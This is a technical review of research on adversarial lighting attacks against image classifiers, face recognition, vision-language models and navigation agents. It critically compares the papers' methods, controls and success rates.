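The changes can be tiny. In one example on Zeng and colleagues' poster, the object is rotated by at most about half a degree and its colour values change by up to 0.09. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a finely controlled robot could reproduce such changes in a real scene. The robot would need to be precise, because a search that stops at the model's first error finds changes that are only just large enough to cause it.

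On CLEVR, the Blender attack succeeded on 22 of 100 pictures within 500 rounds. Pixel attacks with the same method succeeded on 66 in 500 rounds and on 93 in 1,200. Five hundred rounds were too few even for the easier attack, so a longer search would probably succeed on more than 22. Many of the successes came mainly from changing the colour of the object in question, which could have changed the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues inspected the pictures and concluded that the penalty had kept the colour changes small enough to avoid this.

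### Optimised light and random light

Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 adversarial lights under their limit of 0.1 per coefficient. The optimised lights misled the classifier more often than random changes within the same limit, and the same was true of optimised shapes.

The optimiser could have won in two ways, by finding a pattern to which the classifier is sensitive or simply by changing the picture more. Suppose a random light draws each coefficient's change evenly from the range −0.1 to 0.1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation of a pixel's change is

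$$\sigma_I = \rho\,\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{b=0}^{6} G_b^2} \approx 0.042$$

or about 11 of 255 levels, whichever way the surface faces, against up to 33 for an optimised light on an upward-facing surface. Random changes in different coefficients partly cancel, while an optimiser can make them add up. A stricter test would scale up the random lights until they changed the picture by the same $p$ as the optimised ones, and then compare the error rates.

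The rate for random lights comes closer to measuring how often a classifier fails when nobody is attacking it. But those lights come from small, evenly spread changes around a recorded light, and daylight and street lamps don't vary like that.

It also matters for attackers who can't compute derivatives. Suppose 5% of random lights cause an error on a certain object. Someone who tries $k$ of them finds at least one that works with probability

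$$1 - (1-0.05)^k$$

which passes 95% after 59 tries. A rate averaged over many pictures doesn't guarantee this. An average of 5% could also mean that one picture in 20 fails under every light and the rest never do, and then repeated tries would achieve nothing. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to report the share of successful lights for each picture separately.

### Why the two papers' rates are not comparable

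Too many conditions differ between the two papers for their success rates to show which method is stronger.

| Condition | Zeng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attack | 18 levels per colour value in the picture | 0.1 per lighting coefficient, in the comparison with random light |
| Description of the light | Environment map | 49 spherical harmonics per colour channel |
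| Surfaces | Matt or glossy | Matt |
| Choice of pictures | The most confident few in each category | Views, sizes and backgrounds that the network got right |
| Training of the network | ImageNet, then ShapeNet renderings | ImageNet |

The attacks of Zeng and colleagues should benefit from using an environment map, which has more free values than 49 harmonics. But their strict limit on pixel changes, and their use of pictures that the classifier labels confidently, should make success harder.

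Success rates also depend on how the networks were trained. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on images from the same renderer they used for the attack, so its shading was familiar. Liu and colleagues' network was trained only on photographs, and some of its errors may be due to unfamiliar shading rather than the changed lighting. It also classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead of a few dozen, so there were more wrong labels it could assign.

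A fair comparison would attack the same network on the same pictures with both descriptions of light, and plot the success rate against $p$. The plot would show whether a method succeeds more often because it has found a better light or because it is allowed to change the picture more.

### Adversarial lights on other networks

Liu and colleagues tested four other networks on 5,000 adversarial examples optimised against ResNet, without adapting the examples.

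| Network | Adversarial light | Adversarial shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| VGG (2014) | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| SqueezeNet (2016) | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| DenseNet (2017) | 43.5% | 40.1% |

The rates look high for an attack that used no knowledge of these networks. But the table gives no error rates for the unaltered pictures. Liu and colleagues had chosen scenes that ResNet labelled correctly, and the other networks may have got some of them wrong from the start. If a network errs on a share $e$ of the unaltered pictures and on a share $s$ of the altered ones, and the new light never corrects an error, then the true rate of transfer is

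$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

For example, if AlexNet already misclassified half of the unaltered pictures, its 81.2% would fall to 62%. This is worth checking because the less accurate networks in the table have the higher rates. SqueezeNet was designed to match AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer parameters, and the two have nearly the same rates, the highest of the four. The more accurate VGG and DenseNet have lower rates. Less accurate networks may be easier to mislead with a borrowed light, but they also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

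Part of the transfer is probably real. A search over lights has so few effective controls that it can't tailor the picture to the quirks of one network, and broad changes in shading affect every network. The simplest case is a light that leaves the object so dim that any network would do poorly. Testing the same four networks with random lights that change the picture equally strongly would show how much of the transfer comes from the optimisation.

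These results can't be assumed to hold for the vision models of 2026, which differ from the networks in the table in design and in the amount and variety of their training pictures. The table also doesn't show a steady improvement over time that could be extrapolated, since SqueezeNet is newer than VGG and did worse. The test would be easy to repeat, because anyone could submit the finished pictures to a current model for labelling, with the unaltered versions as a control, without access to the model's weights.

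### Adversarial lights from other viewpoints

For a given shape, Liu and colleagues sampled 500 views that the network labelled correctly. They optimised the light or the shape for one or five views, then counted the errors on the other views.

| Views used in the search | Errors on unseen views, light | Errors on unseen views, shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

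The zeros in the first row result from the choice of views. They serve as a control, which the comparison of networks lacks, so every error in the lower rows is due to the changed light or shape. However, the description mentions only one shape, and a different object could give different rates.

A change to the light carries over much better than a dent in the surface. Matt surfaces look equally bright from every direction, but that doesn't explain the difference, because it is also true of dented ones.

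A more likely reason is that the light reaches the whole object. Changing a lighting coefficient brightens or darkens surfaces according to the direction they face, even if they were hidden from the camera during the search. A search over shapes moves only the points that affect the image. The derivatives for the far side of the object are zero, so that side keeps its original shape and the object looks the same from behind as it did before the attack.

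The spatial scale of the changes probably matters as well. The shape search can produce fine wrinkles that fit the network's derivatives pixel by pixel. When the camera moves, the wrinkles land on other pixels and appear stretched or squeezed, so they no longer fit. Shading from a smooth light varies slowly across a smooth surface, so moving the camera changes the shading's appearance less.

Another possible explanation is that the lights changed the pictures more strongly than the dents did, which would cause more errors from any direction. The experiment did not make the two attacks equally visible. Reporting $p$ for both would settle this.

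In *MeshAdv*, Xiao (2019) attacked the classifiers DenseNet and Inception-v3 by altering the shape or texture of meshes, and found that optimising over several views raised the success rate from various viewpoints. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, going from one view to five also raised the success rate for shape changes. The rate rose sixfold, but only from about 3 in 500 views to 18 in 500.

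Liu and colleagues consider a self-driving car that sees a stop sign from different angles as it approaches. Even the better light leaves the label correct in about a third of the unseen views. The car would take many pictures and could combine the labels, so the effect of the attack would depend on whether the wrong labels agree. If the network labels an object "bottle" from one side and "cannon" from another, as it did with the boots on the poster, the correct label could still be the most common. To defeat a vote, an attacker would need a light that produces the same wrong label from most directions. This is a targeted attack over many views, which the published transfer rates don't cover.

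## How often ordinary lighting changes alone cause errors

Describing how lighting affects a classifier takes three separate numbers:

- The **average error** is the share of wrong answers over all scenes and all plausible lights.
- The **vulnerable share** is the share of scenes for which at least one plausible light causes an error.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of scenes for which a particular search, such as one that follows derivatives, finds an error.

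Let $e_s$ be the share of plausible lights under which the classifier mislabels scene $s$. For $S$ scenes,

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} e_s, \qquad \text{vulnerable share} = \frac{\text{number of scenes with } e_s > 0}{S}$$

The vulnerable share can never be smaller than the average error, but it can be much larger. Take two classifiers, each tested on 100 scenes under the same 1,000 lights:

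| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes that never fail | 98 | 20 |
| Scenes that sometimes or always fail | 2, under every light | 80, each under 25 of the 1,000 lights |
| Average error | 2% | 2% |
| Vulnerable share | 2% | 80% |

Testing six random lights on each scene would find an error in only about 11% of classifier B's scenes, while testing 100 would find one in about 74%. Six random lights are a weak test because, at 95% confidence, up to 39% of all lights could still cause errors in a scene that passes.

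The attack success rate also depends on how well the search works. If the search finds a bad light for only half of classifier B's vulnerable scenes, the success rate will be about 40%. If the search can use impossible lights, such as negative ones, the rate can exceed the share of vulnerable scenes. Liu and colleagues' random lights give only a rough idea of the average error.

### Searching for errors without derivatives

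The best evidence on the vulnerable share comes from *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021). They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories, each lit by one to four lamps. Eleven numbers describe each lamp: two for size, three for position, three for the point it is aimed at and three for colour. They drew these numbers, and the camera's, at random from fixed ranges. They then trained networks on the pictures and tested them on new pictures from the same ranges, so unfamiliar lighting can't explain the errors.

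Their renderer supplies derivatives, but they found that following these derivatives rarely led to errors when a scene had so few adjustable numbers. They used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES instead, which needs only the classifier's answers:

1. Start with the lamp settings of a correctly labelled picture.
2. Draw a group of similar settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the current ones.
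3. Render and classify a picture for each, and stop if any label is wrong.
4. Otherwise, move the centre of the distribution towards the settings that came closest to causing an error, and stretch it in the directions that helped.
5. Repeat for at most 15 rounds.

The table gives the results when the search changed only the lamps. The last column estimates the vulnerable share of pictures. If a network labels a share $a$ of random pictures correctly, and the search finds an error for a share $r$ of those, the vulnerable share is at least $(1-a) + a\,r$.

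| Network | Accuracy on random pictures | Search over lamps found an error | Estimated minimum vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 42% | 57% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 36% | 51% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 40% | 51% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 25% | 40% |
| ViT | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| DeiT | 63% | 51% | 69% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 55% | 71% |

The last three are transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. The accuracies are for 3D models that the networks had seen in training, but shown from new views and under new lights.

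Networks may misclassify some scenes in the last column under every light because the view is awkward, so the search results are better evidence of lighting's effect. The camera and object stayed fixed during that search, and the scenes had no adjustable exposure setting. The lamp settings moved by an average of only 4.5% to 7.0% of their range, depending on the network. Madan and colleagues also chose the ranges to keep objects well lit. A person would probably still have recognised most of the objects, but the researchers did not test this.

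The rates are imprecise because rendering is slow, so each comes from only 20 starting pictures, with the procedure repeated ten times. The standard error of the 42% for ResNet18 is about 3.5 percentage points if every repeat used new pictures, and about 11 if all ten used the same 20. Madan and colleagues state that their search stays within the training ranges, but their published pseudocode doesn't show the step that enforces this.

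These lights are plausible only in that the networks had trained on similar ones. The lamp colours are uniformly random, so a deep green lamp is as likely as a white one, and few homes or streets are lit that way. The networks were also fairly weak, making errors on 18% to 42% of random pictures. A classifier that made far fewer errors overall could have a much smaller vulnerable share.

Madan and colleagues looked for camera positions or lights that would explain the errors and found no clear pattern. If the same is true of real scenes, an operator couldn't prevent most failures by avoiding a few difficult conditions such as dusk.

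### Realistic surroundings in a simulator

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator for finding failures of vision models. It uses Blender to place 3D objects in recorded surroundings and change whatever the user selects. Leclerc and colleagues say they mostly study average-case robustness rather than worst-case attacks.

The researchers placed 3D models of 16 kinds of object in 20 surroundings and tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet on the resulting pictures. Its average accuracy in the "gray pier" scene was a fifth of that in "factory yard". The difference may not be due to lighting alone, because each environment map supplied both the light and the visible background, and the researchers also varied the object's position, orientation and size at random.

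A closer test of a coffee mug in 408 surroundings suggests that the background contributes to errors. Accuracy was highest among skies, fields and mountains and lowest indoors and in cities. Leclerc and colleagues found that the mug was harder to classify against backgrounds with more edges. The network also sometimes named objects that weren't there, such as a traffic light on a pavement. Even on a plain white background and from an easy angle, it had labelled the mug correctly only 13.4% of the time, so most errors on this object don't require difficult lighting or a cluttered background.

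Lighting the object with one environment map while showing another behind it would separate the effect of lighting from that of the background, although some combinations would look odd. The simulator can also move the sun to imitate different times of day. Leclerc and colleagues show example images of this but report no error rates.

Leclerc and colleagues also didn't vary the lighting when they checked their results against reality. They built a 3D model of a real room, chose five renderings of each object that the network labelled correctly and five that it labelled incorrectly, and recreated them with real objects and a camera. The scenes differed in the object's position and orientation. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the chosen renderings were errors. Agreement was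 poorer for metallic objects, such as a hammer, whose appearance depends strongly on the light. The researchers report no test of whether people could recognise the objects.

### Photographs of screens and prints

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES by displaying 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and then off, keeping the camera and screen in place. They took five photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture.

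ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. When they were shown on a screen and photographed with automatic exposure, it labelled 34.4% of the photographs correctly with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. Most of the loss therefore came from photographing the screen. The lamps changed accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points for ResNet-50, and by 2.4 to 4.3 points for the other networks in this comparison.

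These differences may hide many changes in individual labels, since turning off the lamps may cause a model to misclassify some photographs and correctly classify others it had got wrong. For ResNet-50, anywhere from 4.4% to 64.4% of the photographs could have switched between right and wrong. Counting these switches would show how often the change in lighting affected whether the model was right.

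With automatic exposure, the camera settings change when the room light does. When Baek and colleagues held the settings fixed and changed only the lamps, accuracy with the lamps on and off differed by up to 18.2 percentage points. That was the largest difference among 27 combinations of settings. The brightest combination records the same scene about 160,000 times as brightly as the darkest, so many of the photographs are nearly black or white. In the groups of settings that suited ResNet-50 best, accuracy was 79.0% with the lamps on and 78.5% with them off.

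A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps can do little more than add reflected light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the same 1,000 pictures on A4 sheets and photographed them under six lamp settings that differed in strength and direction, excluding complete darkness. They call this collection ImageNet-ES Diverse.

The table compares accuracy on both collections for four of the 12 models tested. "Best fixed setting" is the single combination of camera settings with the highest average accuracy across all models and both collections.

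| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained with heavily altered pictures | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% | 64.1% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 82.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% | 58.3% |

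Two large models from 2023, OpenCLIP-h (632 million parameters) and DINOv2-g (1.1 billion), made far fewer errors than ResNet-50, but DINOv2-g still mislabelled 37.2% of the automatically exposed photographs of prints. With one fixed camera setting, its error rate under the same six lights fell to 17.5%, so the camera's automatic settings accounted for more than half of its errors. Printing and photographing the picture must account for some of the rest, but the averages don't show how much the lamps contributed.

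A further test suggests that a suitable exposure can remove much of the effect of the light. Baek and colleagues photographed each print with several camera settings and kept the photograph on which the model was most confident. Under three of the lamp settings, the specially trained ResNet-50 was then 63.9% to 66.5% accurate. Under the same lights, it was 20% to 48.6% accurate with exposures chosen automatically or to suit human viewers.

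Neither group measured how many of the photographs people could recognise. Three people checked the first collection and five checked the second, but only for mistakes in taking the photographs. According to Baek and colleagues, automatic exposure kept picture quality consistent for human viewers in every light, so most of the automatically exposed prints were probably recognisable. With manual settings, some photographs that worked well for the models were so dark or bright that people might struggle to see what they showed.

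Flat prints also leave out much of what lighting does to real objects. A distant lamp can only tint, brighten or dim a print, as it would the face of a road sign. The lamps in this small room were close enough to light a print unevenly, but they couldn't change the shading on a photographed dog's face or move the shadow under its chin. Baek, Park and colleagues note that screens are limited in capturing how light interacts with real 3D objects, and the same is true of prints.

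### Navigation agents under changing room light

An agent that moves through a building makes many decisions in a row, and an early mistake changes what it sees next. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how room lighting affects two such agents, SPOC and FLaRe. The agents follow written instructions in simulated homes to find an object, find an object and pick it up, or visit every room.

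Li and colleagues first ran SPOC on 200 object searches at each of 21 light intensities, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell without a clear trend, and the best and worst intensities differed by nearly ten percentage points. Chance could explain much of that difference. With 200 searches and a success rate near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. In 21 independent tests, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 13 points even if the light had no effect. Li and colleagues reused the same 200 searches at every intensity, so the spread due to chance is probably smaller, but they don't report how large it is.

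They then attacked the agents in two ways. The static attack searches for one light intensity that makes the agent fail. In each round, it runs the task in slightly brighter and slightly darker light, then shifts the intensity towards whichever took the agent further off course. The switching attack starts from that intensity and turns the light off and on during the task. At each step, it compares the agent's next move with the light on and off, and switches the light if that would turn the agent further from its target.

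The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed under normal light but failed under the changed light.

| Agent and task | Random constant intensity | Static attack | Switching at random times | Switching at chosen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.8% | 52.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
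| FLaRe, find an object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.3% | 68.8% | 74.3% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.1% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 74.8% |

The column for random intensities comes closest to an average error, but it lacks a control. The agents choose their actions partly at random, so some tasks would fail on a second attempt under unchanged light. Repeating the tasks in normal light would show how many fail this way.

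The static attack also benefits from repeated attempts because it stops at the first failure. If SPOC had an independent 23.2% chance of failing each object search under a random light, four attempts would produce at least one failure in 65% of cases, more than the static attack's 60.4%. A fair comparison would give the random lights the same number of attempts.

Choosing when to switch the lighting added little in some tasks. Switching at random times already made SPOC fail 85.9% of its object searches, and choosing the times raised this by about ten points. The gain was only about one point when SPOC visited every room, and it was largest, at 19 points, when FLaRe fetched objects. These results allowed unlimited switches. With a single switch, the attack on SPOC's object search succeeded 63.2% of the time, barely more than the static attack.

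The light's intensity could reach zero, either within the allowed range or by switching the light off. Li and colleagues describe dark scenes that hide detail and bright ones that wash it out, but they did not test whether a person could still find the way. They changed no camera settings, but once the agent took a different step under the changed light, its viewpoint changed too. The failure rates therefore describe whole journeys and can't be converted into errors per picture.

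*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test for robots that act on pictures and written instructions, varies the light's colour and direction, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows. It tests camera viewpoints separately. Varying the shadows and highlights one at a time would show how much a renderer misses when it models only matt surfaces and no cast shadows.

### Which numbers exist for current models

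For models close to current ones, researchers have measured only the average error on real photographs, and that figure combines the effects of lighting, printing and exposure. The most recent models in the published comparison are DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, both from 2023. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which adapts camera settings to vision-language models (which process both pictures and text), still uses the same photographs of screens and prints.

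The estimates of the vulnerable share come from small networks trained on renderings. Most published attack success rates are for networks from 2012 to 2017, although *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) extends optimised relighting to vision-language models. Nobody seems to have published any of the three numbers for the leading multimodal models of autumn 2026.

Part of the reason is a lack of suitable pictures. Hull and colleagues say that few researchers attack illumination because few tools can realistically control the light across a whole scene. Controlled experiments still often use renderings. For example, *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) uses ray-traced pictures of a virtual environment where the light can change while the scene stays the same.

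Researchers could use existing photographs to estimate how often lighting alone changes whether a current model labels a picture correctly. ImageNet-ES Diverse contains 30 automatically exposed photographs of each print, five under each of six lights. Researchers could run the model on all of these, and on the original pictures as a control, and count a light as bad for a print if the model mislabels at least three of the five photographs. The estimate would be the share of prints with at least one good and one bad light. It would probably be too low for the full range of indoor lighting, because most of the rare failures would not show up under only six lights.

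## Relit photographs and real lamps

Researchers can take adversarial lighting beyond rendered objects in two ways. They can relight a photograph, using a program to change its apparent illumination and a search to find the change that misleads the model. The objects in the photograph are real, but a computer still makes the picture that the model gets wrong. Researchers can also produce the optimised light with real lamps and photograph the scene, so that the lighting is real too.

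An attack passes the first test if the left-hand condition holds, and the second if the right-hand one does:

$$f(T(x,U)) \ne y \qquad\qquad f(K(s,U_{\text{real}})) \ne y$$

$T$ is the relighting program, $x$ the photograph and $U$ the computed light. $K$ is the camera, $s$ the real scene and $U_{\text{real}}$ the light the lamps produce. An attack can pass the first test and fail the second because $T$ changes the picture differently from how real light would, or because the lamps don't match $U$.

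Neither founding paper includes the second test. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges to test a classifier trained on adversarial lighting, but they did not photograph an object under a light that their attack had optimised. Zeng and colleagues attacked only rendered scenes and left tests with real objects to later work.

### Relighting photographs for vision-language models

*When Lighting Deceives* presents the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which relights photographs to mislead vision-language models. Its main targets are four versions of CLIP, a model that turns a picture or text into a list of numbers. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's numbers with those of each candidate label and picking the closest match.

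The attack has four steps:

1. It describes the light as a few sources, each with a position $(x_i, y_i)$ in the picture, an intensity $a_i$ and a radius $r_i$. Adding up the sources gives a map of the light at every point $z$:

$$F(z) = \sum_i a_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

2. It gives the photograph and this map to IC-Light, a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step). IC-Light generates a relit version of the photograph.
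3. CLIP classifies the relit version, and the attack computes a cost from the result.
4. CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Madan and colleagues also used, draws 20 new sets of sources, favouring those similar to the best so far. The loop runs for up to 200 rounds.

The main experiments use three sources, so the search adjusts 12 numbers. The brightness of a source with a radius of 50 pixels falls to 61% of its central value 50 pixels from the centre and to 14% at 100 pixels. The sources are bright patches in a flat picture, with no colour and no distance from the camera, so IC-Light has to infer how their light would fall on the objects.

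Two terms in the cost are meant to keep the result natural and the lights apart. With $P_c$ for CLIP's confidence in the correct label, the search should lower

$$C = \ln P_c + \alpha\,D(x,x') + \beta\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\ \delta - \|\Lambda_i-\Lambda_j\|)$$

$D$ measures how much the relit picture $x'$ differs from the original, using the internal features of another trained network. The last term penalizes two sources when their settings $\Lambda$ are similar, which stops them from merging into one. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1 and 0.01, and $\delta$ is 50. The published formula adds both penalties to $-\ln P_c$, which the attack is supposed to increase. Increasing that sum would reward visible changes, so the signs here follow the paper's description instead.

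The researchers tested 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels. For each of 30 categories, they chose ten in which the object was clearly visible.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, random light | Accuracy, optimised light | Success rate, optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 53% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 35% |
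| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 14% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 45% |

The last column counts only photographs that the model labelled correctly before relighting, and assumes that relighting never corrected an error. The paper gives 54% for OpenCLIP because it also counts photographs that the model had already mislabelled.

The search succeeds surprisingly rarely, given that it can generate 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. A single random light made OpenCLIP mislabel about 27% of the photographs it had labelled correctly. If the failures were independent, at least one of ten random lights would cause an error on 96% of those photographs, so the failures are probably concentrated in certain photographs. The penalty on visible changes may also have limited the search's success.

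In a separate test on OpenCLIP, the attack succeeded most often with two light sources, not three. One possible reason is that the attacker can't switch off an unhelpful third source. Every source must have an intensity of at least 0.5, and the objective pushes the sources apart, so three sources can't reproduce every arrangement of two. Another possible reason is that the search has to adjust 12 numbers for three sources, instead of eight for two, in the same number of rounds. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

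The researchers also gave the relit pictures to models that write captions and answer questions. As judged by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of the questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% under random light and 43% under optimised light. This shows only limited transfer, because LLaVA-1.6 uses the same OpenAI CLIP encoder that the search had attacked.

### Whether relighting changed only the light

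Random relighting accounts for about half of the lost accuracy on OpenCLIP, 26 of 51 percentage points, and for 26 of 42 on OpenAI CLIP. Some of that loss might come from the image generator rather than the light. IC-Light generates the whole picture anew, which can blur lettering, smooth a texture or redraw a small object. The random-light pictures went through the same generator, so they can't be used to measure this damage. A better control would relight each photograph with a light as close as possible to the original. Any remaining errors would then come from the generator.

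The generator itself seems to make the photographs look less natural. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the original photographs 3.65 on a four-point scale, the randomly relit ones between 2.24 and 2.56, and the optimised ones between 2.11 and 2.17, so most of the drop came from relighting, before any optimisation. The scores don't measure whether people would still give each picture its original label.

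Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, confirm that IC-Light can change more than the light. Users normally guide it with a sentence or a new background picture, and the team found that both alter the content of the image, especially the background. If the background changes, a different caption may be correct. They therefore used a plain colour gradient as the reference picture, and they show examples in which only the lighting seems to change. ITA's light map also contains no objects, so ITA should avoid the worst of this problem.

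Their attack, LightD, has three stages. ChatGPT first suggests two colours and a direction for the light. The program then optimises the colours and the balance between them. Finally, it optimises the reference picture pixel by pixel. The resulting picture can contain any pattern, so it may not correspond to any arrangement of lamps.

That last stage accounts for most of the attack's effect. Yang and colleagues measured its effect on BLIP-2's captions with CIDEr, a score for agreement with human-written captions.

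| What the attack optimised | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photographs) | 1.330 |
| Colours and their balance | 1.136 |
| Reference picture | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Optimising only the colours, which is the stage most like choosing a lamp, produced 37% of the full attack's effect. The comparison does not include pictures that IC-Light relit without optimisation, so the generator could account for part of even this smaller effect.

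Lighting may also contribute less to LightD's effect than the name suggests. On questions about COCO photographs, LightD reduced the accuracy of BLIP, an earlier model, from 86.5% to 58.3%, while an older attack that only changes colours reduced it to 61.2%.

The claim that the pictures look natural is also weak. Yang and colleagues ask ChatGPT for lighting that hides details and makes objects hard to tell apart, which favours lighting that people would struggle with too. They measure naturalness with NIQE, which is calculated without comparing a picture with the original and so can't reveal that an object has changed. In the captioning test on CLIPCap, the attacked COCO pictures scored better than the untouched photographs (8.65 against 9.53, where lower is better).

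The papers describing the two attacks also differ on whether IC-Light is differentiable. *When Lighting Deceives* says it is not, and uses an evolution strategy for that reason. Yang and colleagues follow derivatives through the same model to the reference picture, so the obstacle to using derivatives is probably computing time and memory rather than mathematics.

### Faces, and one volunteer under a real lamp

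A formula limits what relighting can change more strictly than a generator does. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, treat the face as matt and estimate its normals $\mathbf{N}$ and original light $L$ from the photograph. They describe the light with the nine spherical harmonics of bands 0 to 2. If $E(\mathbf{N},L)$ is the resulting shading, the picture under a new light $L'$ is

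$$I' = \frac{E(\mathbf{N},L')}{E(\mathbf{N},L)}\,I$$

The skin's reflectance cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it. If the shading at a point rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its pixel becomes 1.5 times as bright. The same nine numbers apply to all three colour channels, so the hue stays the same.

This formula can't move an eye or redraw a mouth, but it carries over everything that the matt model leaves out. When the light moves, the shadow of the nose and the shine on a cheek stay where they were. Dark areas are also a problem, because raising the shading from 0.02 to 0.2 makes a pixel and its noise ten times as bright. Zhang and colleagues also built a faster version in which one network chooses the light and another draws the relit face, but this version doesn't guarantee that the facial features stay unchanged.

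Face recognition systems turn each face into a list of numbers and compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that two pictures of the same person get a higher similarity than two pictures of different people. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The limit is the largest change allowed in any of the nine coefficients. Zhang and colleagues optimised the lights only against FaceNet.

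| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random, limit 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Optimised, limit 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Random, limit 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Optimised, limit 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

At the higher limit, the light harms all three systems to a similar degree, perhaps because, as with the rendered objects, it is too poor for any system. At a limit of 0.1, even the optimised light barely affects FaceNet, whose AUC stays at 0.995. The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of how it rendered the random lights, one using the formula and the other a relighting network, so part of the gap between random and optimised lights may come from the rendering.

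Zhang and colleagues then took the further step of using a real lamp. They photographed a volunteer in natural light, computed an adversarial light for the photograph, and used a robotic arm to move a bulb until the light on the face resembled the computed one. The similarity to a reference picture of the volunteer changed as follows:

| Picture | Similarity according to FaceNet |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.710 |
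| Relit by computer | 0.311 |
| Photographed under the bulb | 0.590 |

The real light reduced the similarity by 0.120 and the computed one by 0.399, so the real light produced about 30% of the computed effect. Zhang and colleagues judged the computed and photographed versions very similar in appearance, but FaceNet's scores for them differ widely. A real system's threshold determines whether either picture would defeat it. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would reject the computed picture and accept the photograph, and at 0.65 it would reject both.

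The drop of 0.120 is one result from one volunteer. Small changes in expression or pose between photographs also change the similarity, and the paper doesn't report how much the similarity varies when the light stays the same. Taking several photographs of several volunteers under each light would show whether a drop of this size is unusual.

### Projected light

A projector gives an attacker much more control than a lamp, because it can send a different amount of light to each point. If $E$ is the ambient shading and $P(p)$ the projected light that reaches the point $p$, a matt surface has the brightness

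$$I(p) = \rho(p)\,\big[E(\mathbf{n}(p)) + P(p)\big], \qquad P(p) \ge 0$$

The attacker can therefore put a pattern on a flat road sign, which distant light can't do. Projection resembles painting the object in this respect, but a beam can only add light, and it adds little to a dark surface. The same beam adds 16 times as much brightness to white paint with an albedo of 0.8 as to black paint with an albedo of 0.05. The pattern also has to land in the right place, while a change in the room's light affects the whole object even if the object moves a little.

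In an early demonstration, *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) projected a small coloured square onto objects and used the camera's pictures to guide the search, so the results already included the effects of real surfaces and a real camera. Their target was a small classifier with only ten categories. Its confidence in the correct label fell from 98% to 22% for a printed picture of a horse, and from 89% to 43% for a toy car, which it then classified as a truck.

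A second round with ten toy figures included controls, and their results weaken the case for optimisation. Four figures were recognised with almost full confidence under all of the lights. The table gives the average confidence in the correct label for the other six.

| Figure | No projected light | Plain white light | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
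| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

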